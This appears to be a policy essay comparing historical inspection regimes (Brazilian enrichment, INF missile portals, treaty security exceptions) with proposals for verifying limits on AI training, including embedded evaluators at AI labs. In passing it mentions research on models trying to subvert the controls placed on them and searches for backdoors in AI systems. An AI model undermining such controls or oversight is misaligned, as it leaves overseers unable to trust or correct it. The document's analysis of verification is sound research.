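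Brazil could point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which inspectors must avoid "hampering the economic and technological development of the parties", as quoted in NTI's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions*. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* describes persistent rumours that Brazil covered its machines to hide a design it had obtained covertly, perhaps one of Urenco's. Inspectors cannot tell from a covered machine whether its owner invented the design or copied it.

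Brazil and the IAEA settled in stages. In October, Brazil let three inspectors see the pipes and valves connected to the centrifuges but kept the rest hidden behind panels. The inspectors had accepted these limits for a one-day visit and were to decide whether the limits would impede their work, according to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004). In mid-November, a team returned for three days to check the plant against its declared design. Brazil still refused full visual access to the centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*, and the IAEA accepted this in an agreement in principle that month.

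### How to account for uranium behind a panel

Pipes and valves were a sensible compromise because uranium cannot disappear. Everything that enters a plant as feed has to leave as enriched product or as waste, or still be inside. Two equations must therefore balance:

F = P + W

F × f = P × p + W × w

F, P and W are the weights of uranium in the feed, product and waste. The lowercase letters are the shares of uranium-235 in each.

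Suppose an operator feeds in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and makes product at 4 per cent and waste at 0.3 per cent. The equations give about 111 kilograms of product and 889 kilograms of waste. Inspectors can weigh the cylinders and send samples to a laboratory. If they find only 100 kilograms of product, they know that 11 kilograms are missing, even if they have never seen the plant's rotors. Under international standards, measurements at an enrichment plant should balance to within about 0.2 per cent.

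This method misses any uranium that inspectors don't know about. If the hidden machines were twice as productive as Brazil declared, the plant could finish its declared work in six months and spend the other six enriching secret feed, and the books would still balance. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* makes this objection, describing a hook-up that would let Brazil build up a stockpile while inspectors underestimated the plant's capacity. The IAEA had already allowed the Brazilian navy to shield centrifuges at a small pilot plant. Resende would eventually be able to enrich enough uranium for dozens of bombs a year, so a similar error there would matter much more.

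Access to the pipes helps inspectors detect some secret enrichment. The uranium would have to go in and come out somewhere, so inspectors who can see every pipe and valve have a good chance of noticing an extra connection. Detectors on a pipe can also show whether the gas inside is enriched far beyond the declared level. Since the 1990s, inspectors have also wiped surfaces to collect tiny particles, which may remain for years after an operator cleans up.

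The plant opened in 2006, and inspections have continued. Nobody has publicly shown that Brazil diverted any uranium. The critics' fears of a large hidden capacity look less serious now, because the plant grew very slowly and by the early 2020s could not fully supply even one of the country's power reactors. This outcome is weak evidence of whether inspectors would have caught a more determined state.

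### Hercules, Votkinsk and the X-ray machine

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. One of them, the Soviet SS-20, was hard to distinguish from the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. A factory at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, had made the SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, and it shipped them in canisters of similar size and weight. The most useful difference inside the canisters was the length of the missile's second stage, which was 2.87 metres for the SS-20 and 3.07 metres for the SS-25, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official American history that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online.

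Votkinsk and its secrets belonged to the Soviet state, but the plant that Soviet inspectors went to, at Magna in Utah, belonged to a private company, Hercules. Hercules had made motors there for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987 and still produced other rocket motors. Magna was the only American defence plant ever to have Soviet inspectors continuously on site, according to FAS's *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The government and Hercules trained every employee in security precautions, and the company put a two-mile double fence around the area.

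The treaty let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence and check what came out, but not enter the plant. At Magna, the Soviet inspectors could ignore anything too small to be the largest stage of a Pershing II. If a vehicle could hold a cargo at least 3.25 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter, they looked inside it and measured any missile stage with a tape and a rod. Specially equipped vehicles carrying explosives such as nitroglycerin drove through without stopping. So the inspectors could learn the outer dimensions of Hercules's large motors but not how the company made them.

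Hercules had little protection for what the Soviet inspectors did learn. Under the inspection protocol, also in the FAS collection, an inspector needed the inspecting government's permission to disclose information. Moscow could therefore decide what to do with facts about an American company's products, and neither Hercules nor Washington could object.

At Votkinsk, American inspectors could have a canister opened for inspection eight times a year. This was a useful deterrent but a weak check. If the factory shipped 80 missiles in a year and one was a disguised SS-20, eight random openings would have a one in ten chance of finding it. The Americans therefore wanted to use a machine called CargoScan to X-ray every missile that left the factory.

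The two governments agreed the rules for this in December 1989. FAS's *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* shows how tightly they limited the measurement. The missile passed the beam in its railcar at about 18 centimetres a second. The Soviets put two markers on the outside of the car, and the Americans had to switch the beam on at one and off at the other. The image covered 339 centimetres, slightly more than the length of the second stage, and showed only two strips along the missile's top and bottom edges. It left out a 139-centimetre band in the middle, where an X-ray would presumably have revealed most about the motor.

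Each dot in the image represented 7.2 millimetres, so the 20-centimetre difference between the two missiles came to about 28 dots, easily enough to tell them apart. The Soviets could shield the rest of the missile, and they put radiation detectors on the railcar to check where the beam had fallen. If an image showed too much, the Americans had to erase it and scan again while the Soviets watched.

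Despite these rules, Soviet officials objected after the Americans declared the machine ready in February 1990. According to the official history in the FAS collection, they disputed its magnetic tape storage, operating procedures and safety rules. Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets also worried the X-ray might reveal design details or affect the missile's solid fuel.

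On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. Both sides watched over it for eight days in a building at the gate. Lifflander writes that guards put down their rifles and inspectors threw a foam football around. On 9 March the Soviets opened the canister at the Americans' request, and the inspectors saw three stages, so the missile was probably an SS-25. The Soviets then sent it away unscanned, and two more missiles left the same day.

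Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine was allowed to show. By the end of March, the machine was scanning missiles. According to Lifflander, the Americans called the incident an "ambiguity" rather than a violation, which probably made it easier for the Soviets to give way.

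After that the system worked. Inspectors stayed at Votkinsk for the full 13 years, and Americans remained there until 2009 under a later treaty, START. But inspectors at the gate could see only what passed through it. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 over a banned cruise missile that it accused Russia of developing. That missile came from a different manufacturer and appeared after the treaty's inspections had ended.

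### Leverage, reciprocity and a narrow question

| | Chinese audits | Resende | INF plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure on the host | Loss of access to American stock markets | Diplomatic pressure, and the need for an agreed inspection plan | Collapse of a treaty both sides wanted |
| What the host could inspect in return | Very little | Nuclear plants in Argentina, under a separate agreement | A missile plant on the other side |
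| What inspectors saw | Complete papers | Uranium, pipes and valves | Dimensions, and part of an X-ray image |
| Length of the main refusal | More than a decade | About seven months | Less than four weeks |

China allowed the fullest access, under the heaviest pressure. The threat worked because the companies it would have hurt wanted something only the United States could offer. It would be harder to repeat with AI, because American developers do not depend on selling their models in China, and several Chinese developers raise their money at home or from the state. Advanced chips would give the United States some leverage over China, but China has much less over OpenAI or Anthropic. A group of countries with a large market might do better if it made inspection a condition of selling there.

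Pressure can also fail because the host can remove whatever it least wants to show and comply with the rest. PetroChina's departure did China little harm, since the company could still sell shares in Hong Kong and Shanghai. A government could similarly move its most capable AI models into a military programme outside the agreement, then open its commercial models to inspection.

At the missile plants, reciprocity gave each government something to lose and restrained what it asked for. The United States had pressed hardest for inspectors at factory gates, according to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, but the Soviets could demand at Magna whatever the Americans demanded at Votkinsk. The Americans who designed CargoScan had to accept that the Soviets might install their own imaging machine outside Hercules. The audit protocol is also formally reciprocal, but few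 American companies list their shares in mainland China, so Chinese inspectors have little to look at.

How narrow the inspectors' question was seems to have mattered at least as much. At Votkinsk the inspectors had to tell 2.87 metres from 3.07, so they needed only a small part of an image. The IAEA needed a balance of weights and some assurance about the pipes. The PCAOB wanted to know whether an auditor had done a good job, which no single measurement can show, so it insisted on seeing everything. Its dispute was also by far the longest. Three cases cannot prove a rule, and the PCAOB dispute lasted so long partly because Congress made no serious threat until 2020. But it makes sense that a government would resist longest when inspectors cannot say in advance which pages they will need.

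A capability finding could involve either kind of question. Inspectors could report the answer to "Can this model complete these 32 steps without help?" without describing the model. To answer "Has this developer trained anything stronger than it has declared?", they would have to go through logs and conduct interviews, much as the PCAOB went through audit papers.

### Where AI differs

The worst leak from Votkinsk would have given American engineers some ideas about a rocket motor, and they would still have had to build one. Khan's stolen designs were far more damaging, but Pakistan needed years and a network of suppliers to turn them into working centrifuges. A stolen copy of a model's weights would be usable the same day, and the owner might not notice the theft. So a host will reasonably demand much stronger safeguards for an inspection that involves the weights than the Soviets demanded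 for their missile.

Inspectors at an AI company's gate would also have little to look at. Votkinsk had one railway line and one road, and every missile that left was at least 14 metres long. The weights of a leading model fit on a few hard drives, or can be sent over a network. Often they don't need to leave the data centre at all, because the owner can use the model from anywhere.

Computing leaves some outward traces, mainly electricity use and heat. A cluster of 20,000 advanced chips might draw around 30 megawatts, which is hard to hide from the electricity company. But an inspector cannot tell from a power bill which model the chips were training, and may not be able to reliably distinguish training from answering customers' questions. Uranium enrichment leaves much more useful evidence. The waste from last year's enrichment is still in its cylinders, and inspectors' wipes may pick up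 particles the operator missed. After a chip finishes a job, the only record is usually a log kept by the developer.

An inspector could still try to balance chip time as the IAEA balances uranium. The 90-day run in the earlier example used 20,000 chips, or 43.2 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs, repairs and idle time add up to that figure, no chip time is missing. But DeepSeek reported using only 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3, so a gap of 6.5 per cent would be enough to hide a run of that size. To match the 0.2 per cent expected of an enrichment plant, inspectors would have to account for all but about 86,000 chip-hours. Even if the total matched exactly, a developer could have mislabelled a job, and inspectors have no equivalent of a laboratory sample to check what the chips did.

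Measurements of AI models also go out of date faster than measurements of missiles. The length of an SS-25's second stage did not change from one year to the next, but AISI's April results for Mythos were out of date by mid-May. The PCAOB's staff needed nine weeks to inspect eight audits and another five months to publish their reports. At that speed, an international body would often be judging a model that its developer had already replaced.

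Copying does give inspectors one advantage they lacked at Votkinsk, where they could not scan a missile once it had left the plant. A developer could put a copy of the weights into sealed storage at its own site, with locks controlled by both sides. If a dispute like the one of March 1990 took months to settle, inspectors could still test the same model afterwards, while the developer kept using the original.

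## Treaty clauses that let a state withhold company data

China, Brazil and the Soviet Union argued about what inspectors could see after the inspectors had already asked to see it. Negotiators can settle part of that argument in advance by writing a security exception into the treaty, a clause that lets a state withhold information or access on grounds of national security. The broadest clauses require a government only to declare that disclosure would harm it, while narrower ones also require it to offer inspectors something in place of what it withholds.

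### Whatever the state considers harmful

The broadest clause is Article XXI(a) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which was drafted in 1947 and is now part of the law of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under this security exception, nothing in the agreement requires a member to furnish information "the disclosure of which it considers contrary to its essential security interests". The words "it considers" make the member's own opinion the test. The clause covers any information, so a company's test results could qualify as well as military plans.

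The United States relied on this paragraph in 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls. American officials refused to name the goods they considered most strategic, and the other members rejected the complaint.

No WTO panel has decided how far it can review a refusal under paragraph (a). Panels have ruled on paragraph (b), which allows a member to take action that "it considers necessary" to protect the same interests. The first such ruling was *Russia* (2019), in which Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking its road and rail freight to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that only it could judge its own security, and the United States, as a third party, agreed that the panel could not rule on the matter.

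The panel disagreed. Paragraph (b) applies only in listed circumstances, such as war or another "emergency in international relations", and the list would not constrain members if each could decide for itself whether those circumstances existed. So the panel determined for itself that there was an emergency. It let Russia define its security interests and judge what was necessary to protect them, provided that Russia acted in good faith and its measures had a plausible connection with the emergency. Russia met both conditions and won the case.

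Other governments have had less success with the security defence. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar, but saw no plausible connection between that emergency and the Saudi failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster. In 2022 panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no emergency of the required kind, according to Third World Network, an advocacy organisation. The United States appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which no longer had any members, and this left the rulings without legal force. The United States still maintains that each member alone can decide whether its security defence is valid, a view that every panel to consider it has rejected, as Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* points out.

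These rulings would be little help against a government that withheld a developer's files. Paragraph (a) has no list of circumstances, so the panel's main argument in the Russian case does not apply to it. A panel could still require good faith, but it would have to judge, without seeing the information, whether disclosing it would be harmful.

Russia withheld information in the transit case too. It refused to describe the emergency and instead asked a "hypothetical question" about unrest, refugees and sanctions in a neighbouring country. Its representative said this was to avoid introducing information that Russia could not disclose. Ukraine objected that Russia could not use paragraph (a) to escape its burden of proof. The panel did not need to settle that point, because the situation was public knowledge and Russia had identified it clearly enough. In a dispute over an AI developer's unpublished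 test results, no public information could replace what was withheld.

Under WTO dispute rules, members should answer a panel's requests for information "promptly and fully", and the appeals body ruled in 1999 that panels may draw inferences from a refusal. It is unclear whether they may do so when a member invokes paragraph (a). An AI treaty that copied the paragraph should settle this, because otherwise a state could argue that its refusal was not evidence of anything.

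### Activities the treaty leaves out

The United States has a narrower exception in its Additional Protocol with the IAEA. An Additional Protocol supplements a country's basic inspection agreement and gives the IAEA more information and wider access. As a recognised nuclear weapon state, the United States did not have to accept one. In *22 USC 8101*, Congress described the decision as a voluntary step to open American civil nuclear activities to the same inspections that other countries accept.

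Article 1.b of the Protocol excludes activities of "direct national security significance" to the United States, along with the places and information associated with them. The rest of the text is nearly identical to the model that other countries use, according to *Additional Protocol*, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The older inspection agreement, in force since 1980, contains a similar exclusion.

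The US government invokes the exclusion, and neither the IAEA nor the company operating the site can overrule it. The government also decides which facilities are eligible for inspection under the older agreement, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Additional Protocol Bulletin* (2008).

A company with trade secrets but no defence work has to rely on managed access. This is inspection under agreed limits, such as covered equipment or restricted routes, that protect unrelated secrets. *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021), from the US nuclear weapons agency NNSA, lists arranging managed access on request among the IAEA's duties. But the United States kept the right to decide when and where to use it, according to NTI (2021).

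Much remains open to inspection, including civilian reactors, fuel plants, uranium mines and records of trade in nuclear equipment. The U.S. Code's *IAEA inspections and visits* requires government staff to accompany inspectors at all times and bars nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism from taking part. It also requires the president to have the security risks assessed at least every five years.

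The exclusion does little damage to nuclear verification because the United States is known to have nuclear weapons, so the IAEA does not need to prove that it has none. An AI treaty, by contrast, would limit the United States and China themselves. If either could exclude any model that its intelligence agencies used, the most capable models might escape inspection while weaker ones were still inspected.

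The word "direct" offers some protection. A government reading it in good faith could not exclude a commercial chatbot just because the developer's success benefited the country. But a government that regards its leading developers' trade secrets as a national security interest might interpret the word more broadly, and no one else could correct that interpretation.

### Managed access and the American exceptions

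The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) access to commercial chemical plants. It gives governments no general right to refuse an inspection on security grounds. A government can limit what inspectors see, but it still has to show that it is complying.

The rules are most explicit for challenge inspections, which one member can demand at any site in another. The host has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them onto the site. It can then remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. It can also restrict chemical analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present. But it must allow as much access as it can. If it withholds something, it must make every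 reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way, and it may not use these protections to hide a violation.

A separate annex protects what the inspectors learn. The OPCW grades information by sensitivity, and its staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. A commission can hear disputes about leaks. The American chemical industry helped shape these rules and lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty.

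Some of these protections would work badly for AI. When a chemical plant logs off its computers, inspectors can still examine the tanks and pipes, but at an AI developer they would have almost nothing left to inspect. Limiting an analysis to a yes-or-no result is more promising. This is harder for AI, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), because chemical inspectors can ask whether a substance is present, whereas AI inspectors have to ask whether a capability is dangerous. The treaty would have to define the capability as a set of tasks before inspectors could report a yes or no.

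American law restricts inspections more than the Convention does. When the Senate approved the Convention in 1997, it required that no sample collected in the United States be sent to a foreign laboratory. Congress put this ban into the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The Act also lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility if the president determines that the inspection may threaten national security.

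The Convention contains neither exception and does not allow reservations to its articles. A president could therefore refuse an inspection legally under American law but would probably break the treaty by doing so. No president is known to have used the power. Critics have warned that other governments could claim the same right, and the United States would then find it hard to object.

The ban on exporting samples is less serious, because inspectors can do some analysis on site and the OPCW has approved American laboratories. But other members would have to trust a result produced inside the country under suspicion. An equivalent rule for AI would let inspectors examine a training log or a copy of the weights in California but not take either to their headquarters. A state could reasonably ask for that rule, because a thief could easily use stolen weights. Inspectors would then need to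 bring their own equipment or have some other way to check that the developer's computers were not giving false results.

### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

In 2001 the United States rejected a treaty text with similar protections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and from 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to create one. The chairman's 2001 draft required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. An international organisation would visit some of them at random and could investigate suspected violations.

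On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not accept the draft and that rewriting parts of it would not help. He argued that the visits would put national security and confidential business information at risk, because they could expose American work on defences against biological attack and the secrets of drug and biotechnology companies. He also argued that the visits would bring little benefit. Many legitimate sites have equipment that could make a weapon, so inspectors who visited a few would be unlikely to find a violator or clear an innocent state.

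The protocol's defenders replied that the draft already protected secrets. During a random visit the host would decide how much the visitors saw, and in an investigation it could use managed access to limit what inspectors saw. OPCW inspectors had been visiting chemical companies under comparable rules for four years without a known serious problem. The defenders wanted visits to make cheating riskier, because a government would have to keep a false declaration consistent with what visitors might find. They did not expect visits to prove a state innocent. Some also complained that American negotiators had spent years weakening the inspections and were now rejecting them as too weak.

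The defenders had the better argument about routine visits, because a company was unlikely to lose a secret that its government was free to withhold from the visitors. The industry had more reason to worry about samples. A competitor who obtained a few cells of a company's production strain might be able to grow more, much as a thief can copy a model's weights, whereas a sample of an ordinary chemical reveals its composition but does not reproduce itself.

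The security concern was also real, though perhaps it didn't help the American case. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed secret American biodefence projects, including a copy of a Soviet-designed germ bomblet. Officials said the work was defensive and legal, but some arms control experts doubted that the Convention allowed it. Inspectors might have exposed a legitimate defence secret, a violation, or work whose legality was unclear.

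The negotiations collapsed after the American decision, and the Convention still has no inspectorate. The United States considered managed access sufficient when the chemical industry supported a treaty, but not when the drug industry and the biodefence agencies both had information to protect. AI developers that sell to the public and also work for intelligence agencies are closer to the second case.

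### The secrecy terms of a draft AI treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has no general security exception. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a sixtieth of the imaginary 90-day run. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

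To get that approval, a state would have to give the treaty's technical body the training code, the data and any other documents it requested. Staff would see the data under supervision, with a log of who had looked at what, and inspectors could not take data or storage devices away. The commentary lists trade secrets and classified data among what these precautions should protect, so the drafters evidently expected inspectors to see some classified material. If a state withheld too much, the body could refuse to allow the run.

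The draft would let military and intelligence data centres rely more on automated monitoring and give foreigners less physical access, but the body would still have to establish that nobody was using the chips for banned training. If it could not, the chips would have to be switched off. This reverses the usual effect of a secrecy claim, because a state that withheld the necessary evidence would lose the use of its chips.

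The United States and China could get around these terms. They would be the first members of the executive council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. A challenge inspection would need the agreement of every council member, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites without mentioning secrecy. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's executive council votes to stop it. Britain would have no council vote under the draft, though like every inspected party it would have to approve the individual inspectors. Once the council had agreed, the host would have 24 hours to open the site.

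The council would also need consensus to declare a violation, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. But the draft allows parties to respond to a suspected violation with sanctions, cyber operations or, as a last resort, military force, so a Chinese veto would not stop the United States from acting on its own suspicion. That may deter unreasonable refusals, but it could also turn an honest dispute over secrets into a dangerous confrontation.

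Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. States have tended not to demand challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful protector, and accusing the United States or China would be even harder. Even with an automatic trigger, the host could still argue about what inspectors saw after they arrived.

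The draft's promises of confidentiality also conflict with its requirement that the technical body pass everything it learns to the United States and China. Inspectors must pass on only what is relevant to the treaty. Parties would normally receive only a summary of the body's tests on a model, though the body's head could share details with them or the public if this might be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. The drafters presumably wanted both countries to be able to check the evidence themselves, but a Chinese developer's secrets would be kept from the United States only if inspectors left them out of their records.

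### Test results designated secret on Monday

Suppose inspectors are due on Tuesday to find out whether a model can take over a well-defended computer network without help. The developer has already tested this, and on Monday its government designates the results secret. (In the United States this would require some government involvement in the test, such as a contract; in China it would not.)

| Treaty clause | What the government could do on Tuesday | What inspectors could still obtain |
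|---|---|---|
| GATT Article XXI(a) | Withhold the results because it considers disclosure harmful | Whatever else the treaty entitles them to, unless the government claims that this is harmful too |
| Exclusion in the US Additional Protocol | Withhold the results if they concern an activity of direct national security significance | Commercial records unconnected with that activity |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Cover or remove the results | Another way to resolve their concern, such as a new test |
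| The same Convention under American law | Refuse the whole inspection by presidential decision | Nothing, though the refusal would probably break the treaty |
| 2001 biological weapons protocol | Withhold the results during a random visit; limit access during an investigation | What the host chose to show on a visit; more in an investigation |
| Draft AI treaty | Vote against a challenge inspection, if it sits on the council | Documents and tests in the routine monitoring of an approved run |

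The Monday designation might be honest, though it looks suspicious. Officials may have read the results only after the inspectors announced their visit, and then found that the results described unrepaired flaws in military software. Under a clause like Article XXI(a), the body could ask whether the government was acting in good faith, and the date would be some evidence that it was not, but the body would still have no right to see the results.

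The exclusion should apply only if the test was part of an activity of direct national security significance on the day the developer ran it. The secrecy stamp alone should not be enough. If the developer was testing a product for ordinary customers, Monday's decision did not change that. But the government that made the decision would also judge whether the test qualified.

Managed access works best here because the inspectors need to know what the model can do, and they can learn that without the old results. The government would have to help them find out some other way. It could let them run their own test and report only whether the model passed, without revealing which flaws the test used. A government with nothing to hide about the model's abilities would have little reason to object. If it also refused the new test, the need to keep the flaws in the old results secret would no longer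 explain its refusal.

A treaty could also base inspectors' access to a file on whether it was already designated secret on the day the body announced the inspection. A state could still designate a file later to protect it from the public and other states, but not to keep it from the inspectors. Governments might respond by designating far more files in advance, so the rule would work only if the treaty also required them to offer a substitute for any file they had already made secret.

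## Ways to reach a finding without handing over the secret

A government will accept a new test in place of secret results only if it believes that the inspectors cannot carry away other secrets while they run it. Ordinary trade secret law gives it little assurance. If an inspector breaks a nondisclosure agreement and a rival firm uses the leaked method, the owner can sue for damages and ask a court to stop the rival, but a foreign intelligence service is not bound by the agreement and will ignore the court. Suing the inspector may also be difficult, because staff of international organisations usually have some legal immunity.

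Damages also compensate only the firm. If a leaked test report showed a foreign navy how to disable a country's sonar, the developer might recover its lost sales, but no payment would restore the country's advantage at sea. So inspections have to be designed to prevent leaks.

Spies and thieves may also target the inspectors. In August, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key to public models in March, and in May METR saw attackers probing its systems and trying to reach internal data. It believes they got nothing sensitive. METR (2026) had described its precautions in February. Only the researchers on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's answers, and even among themselves they call the model by an animal code name such as "playful-panda".

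The danger increases with the depth of access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish black-box access, in which a tester can only query the model, from white-box access to its weights, training data and development records. They list seven kinds of risk, including model theft, stolen credentials and accidental exposure. They considered private evaluators, not government inspectors, and an international body would probably face greater risks because more governments would want to recruit its staff as spies.

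### National institutes that report to the body

Foreigners see least if each country's own institute does the testing. CAISI would test American models, a Chinese institute would test Chinese ones, and each would send only a score or a pass mark to the international body. No foreigner would have access to the weights, so the developer would not need an export licence to admit the testers.

The weakness is that the body has to trust an institute that answers to the government under suspicion. If the institute would report a clean result whether or not the state was cheating, a body that saw a 20 per cent chance of cheating before the report should still see a 20 per cent chance after it. China would have particular reason to doubt CAISI, because the US government refocused it on national security in 2025. According to Hurel and colleagues, CAISI's work now includes looking for backdoors in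 adversaries' AI systems.

Officials could also classify CAISI's scores, as they can any government test results. So before anyone knew the result, the treaty would have to oblige the government to pass it on.

Nuclear inspectors partly solve the problem of trust by checking each state's own accounts of its nuclear material against independent measurements. An AI body might likewise write its own test and send observers to watch the institute run it. The observers could confirm that nobody changed the score, but not that the institute had tested the developer's best model.

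Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, although some of the most severe dangers may arise much earlier, when the company is already using the model internally. Testing only before release could also miss violations of a treaty that halts training at a threshold, because a developer could break the treaty with a model it never releases.

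### Tests on the developer's premises

Outside testers can instead go to the developer and run their own tests on its computers, so that the weights stay there. They leave with a report, which the company usually reads first. The testers have to trust that the company has given them the right model, and they are trusted to keep anything outside the report confidential. The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI gave private evaluators in 2026 show what developers will accept without a treaty requiring them to.

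Anthropic's terms became more generous during the year. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

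On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

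In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its examples of commercially sensitive information are about computing and training, which is what an inspector would need most to verify a halt.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) drew on extensive private data. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator can therefore raise doubts about a threshold in public without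 publishing the evidence behind them, which is much of what a capability finding would require.

OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged on 12 September to give evaluators employee-level access, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). On 16 November the company announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but concludes that they do not meet the pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found them much more restrictive than what Altman had pledged.

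Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of the agreements in detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about internal-only models, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

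Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo can also publicly explain the limits it worked under.

Funding is another weak point. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic argues that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). OpenAI covers Transluce's computing and workspace but does not otherwise pay it. Member states would fund an international body, so it would not depend on the firms, but it might worry about offending its largest contributors.

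### The same powers in a government's hands

A government that must admit foreign inspectors could point to these agreements and ask why its state secrets should have less protection than OpenAI's trade secrets. The question would be reasonable, because a leak of state secrets can do more harm. But each power would also help a government that had broken the treaty.

| What a developer can do now | What a government could do with the same power |
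|---|---|
| Approve the evaluator's staff | Exclude inspectors from a rival country |
| Refuse requests for more access | Keep inspectors away from jobs run for the armed forces |
| Redact non-public information | Remove the evidence for a finding |
| Ask for a delay | Hold back a result until it is out of date |
| Bar results about internal-only models | Keep every unreleased model out of the findings |

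The last of these would defeat a halt on training, because the model in dispute would often be unreleased. Delay could do nearly as much damage. AISI's first results for Mythos were out of date within about a month, so a 60-day wait could make a correct finding useless.

METR's terms suggest a compromise in which a treaty could limit redactions to narrow categories and let the inspection body say how far each one affected its conclusion. The treaty might also protect the conclusion, so that a government could redact the reasons but never stop the body from reporting "passed", "did not pass" or "could not determine". A small panel with members from both sides might receive the full text, as OpenAI's safety committee does, though a government that feared the panel's foreign members would resist this.

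### Whole-Lab Inspection

AI Frontiers' guest essay *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. Under this Whole-Lab Inspection, inspectors would have access to nearly everything. They could walk around offices and data centres, question employees, and read company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but they could not change anything.

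The essay argues that this needs no new technology, because companies already log their experiments and most record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI agents to search these records for suspicious activity. To rule out hidden projects, they would compare the chips at declared sites with the sales records of the few companies that make advanced chips, then check satellite images and electricity use.

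This is the only design here that could soon show whether a developer has trained anything stronger than it declared. It could also enforce rules that a test cannot check, such as a ban on AI systems designing their successors without human supervision.

It also exposes the most information. The essay acknowledges that companies would become transparent to a rival's inspectors but argues, much as Toner did, that spies can already get at their secrets. This argument is fairly convincing for training methods, which people carry in their heads anyway. It is weaker for everything else, because an inspector could read all the files in order, without having to find and steal each one as a spy does.

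The essay does not deal with classified work. At a company whose engineers help the NSA, messages and logs may contain state secrets, and American officials would have to remove these before a Chinese inspector could search the rest. The inspector would have to trust that the officials had removed nothing else. The design therefore suits a developer with little military work much better than it suits Anthropic.

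The essay compares its plan to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's warheads, but those inspectors learned far less from a count than an inspector would learn from a work log.

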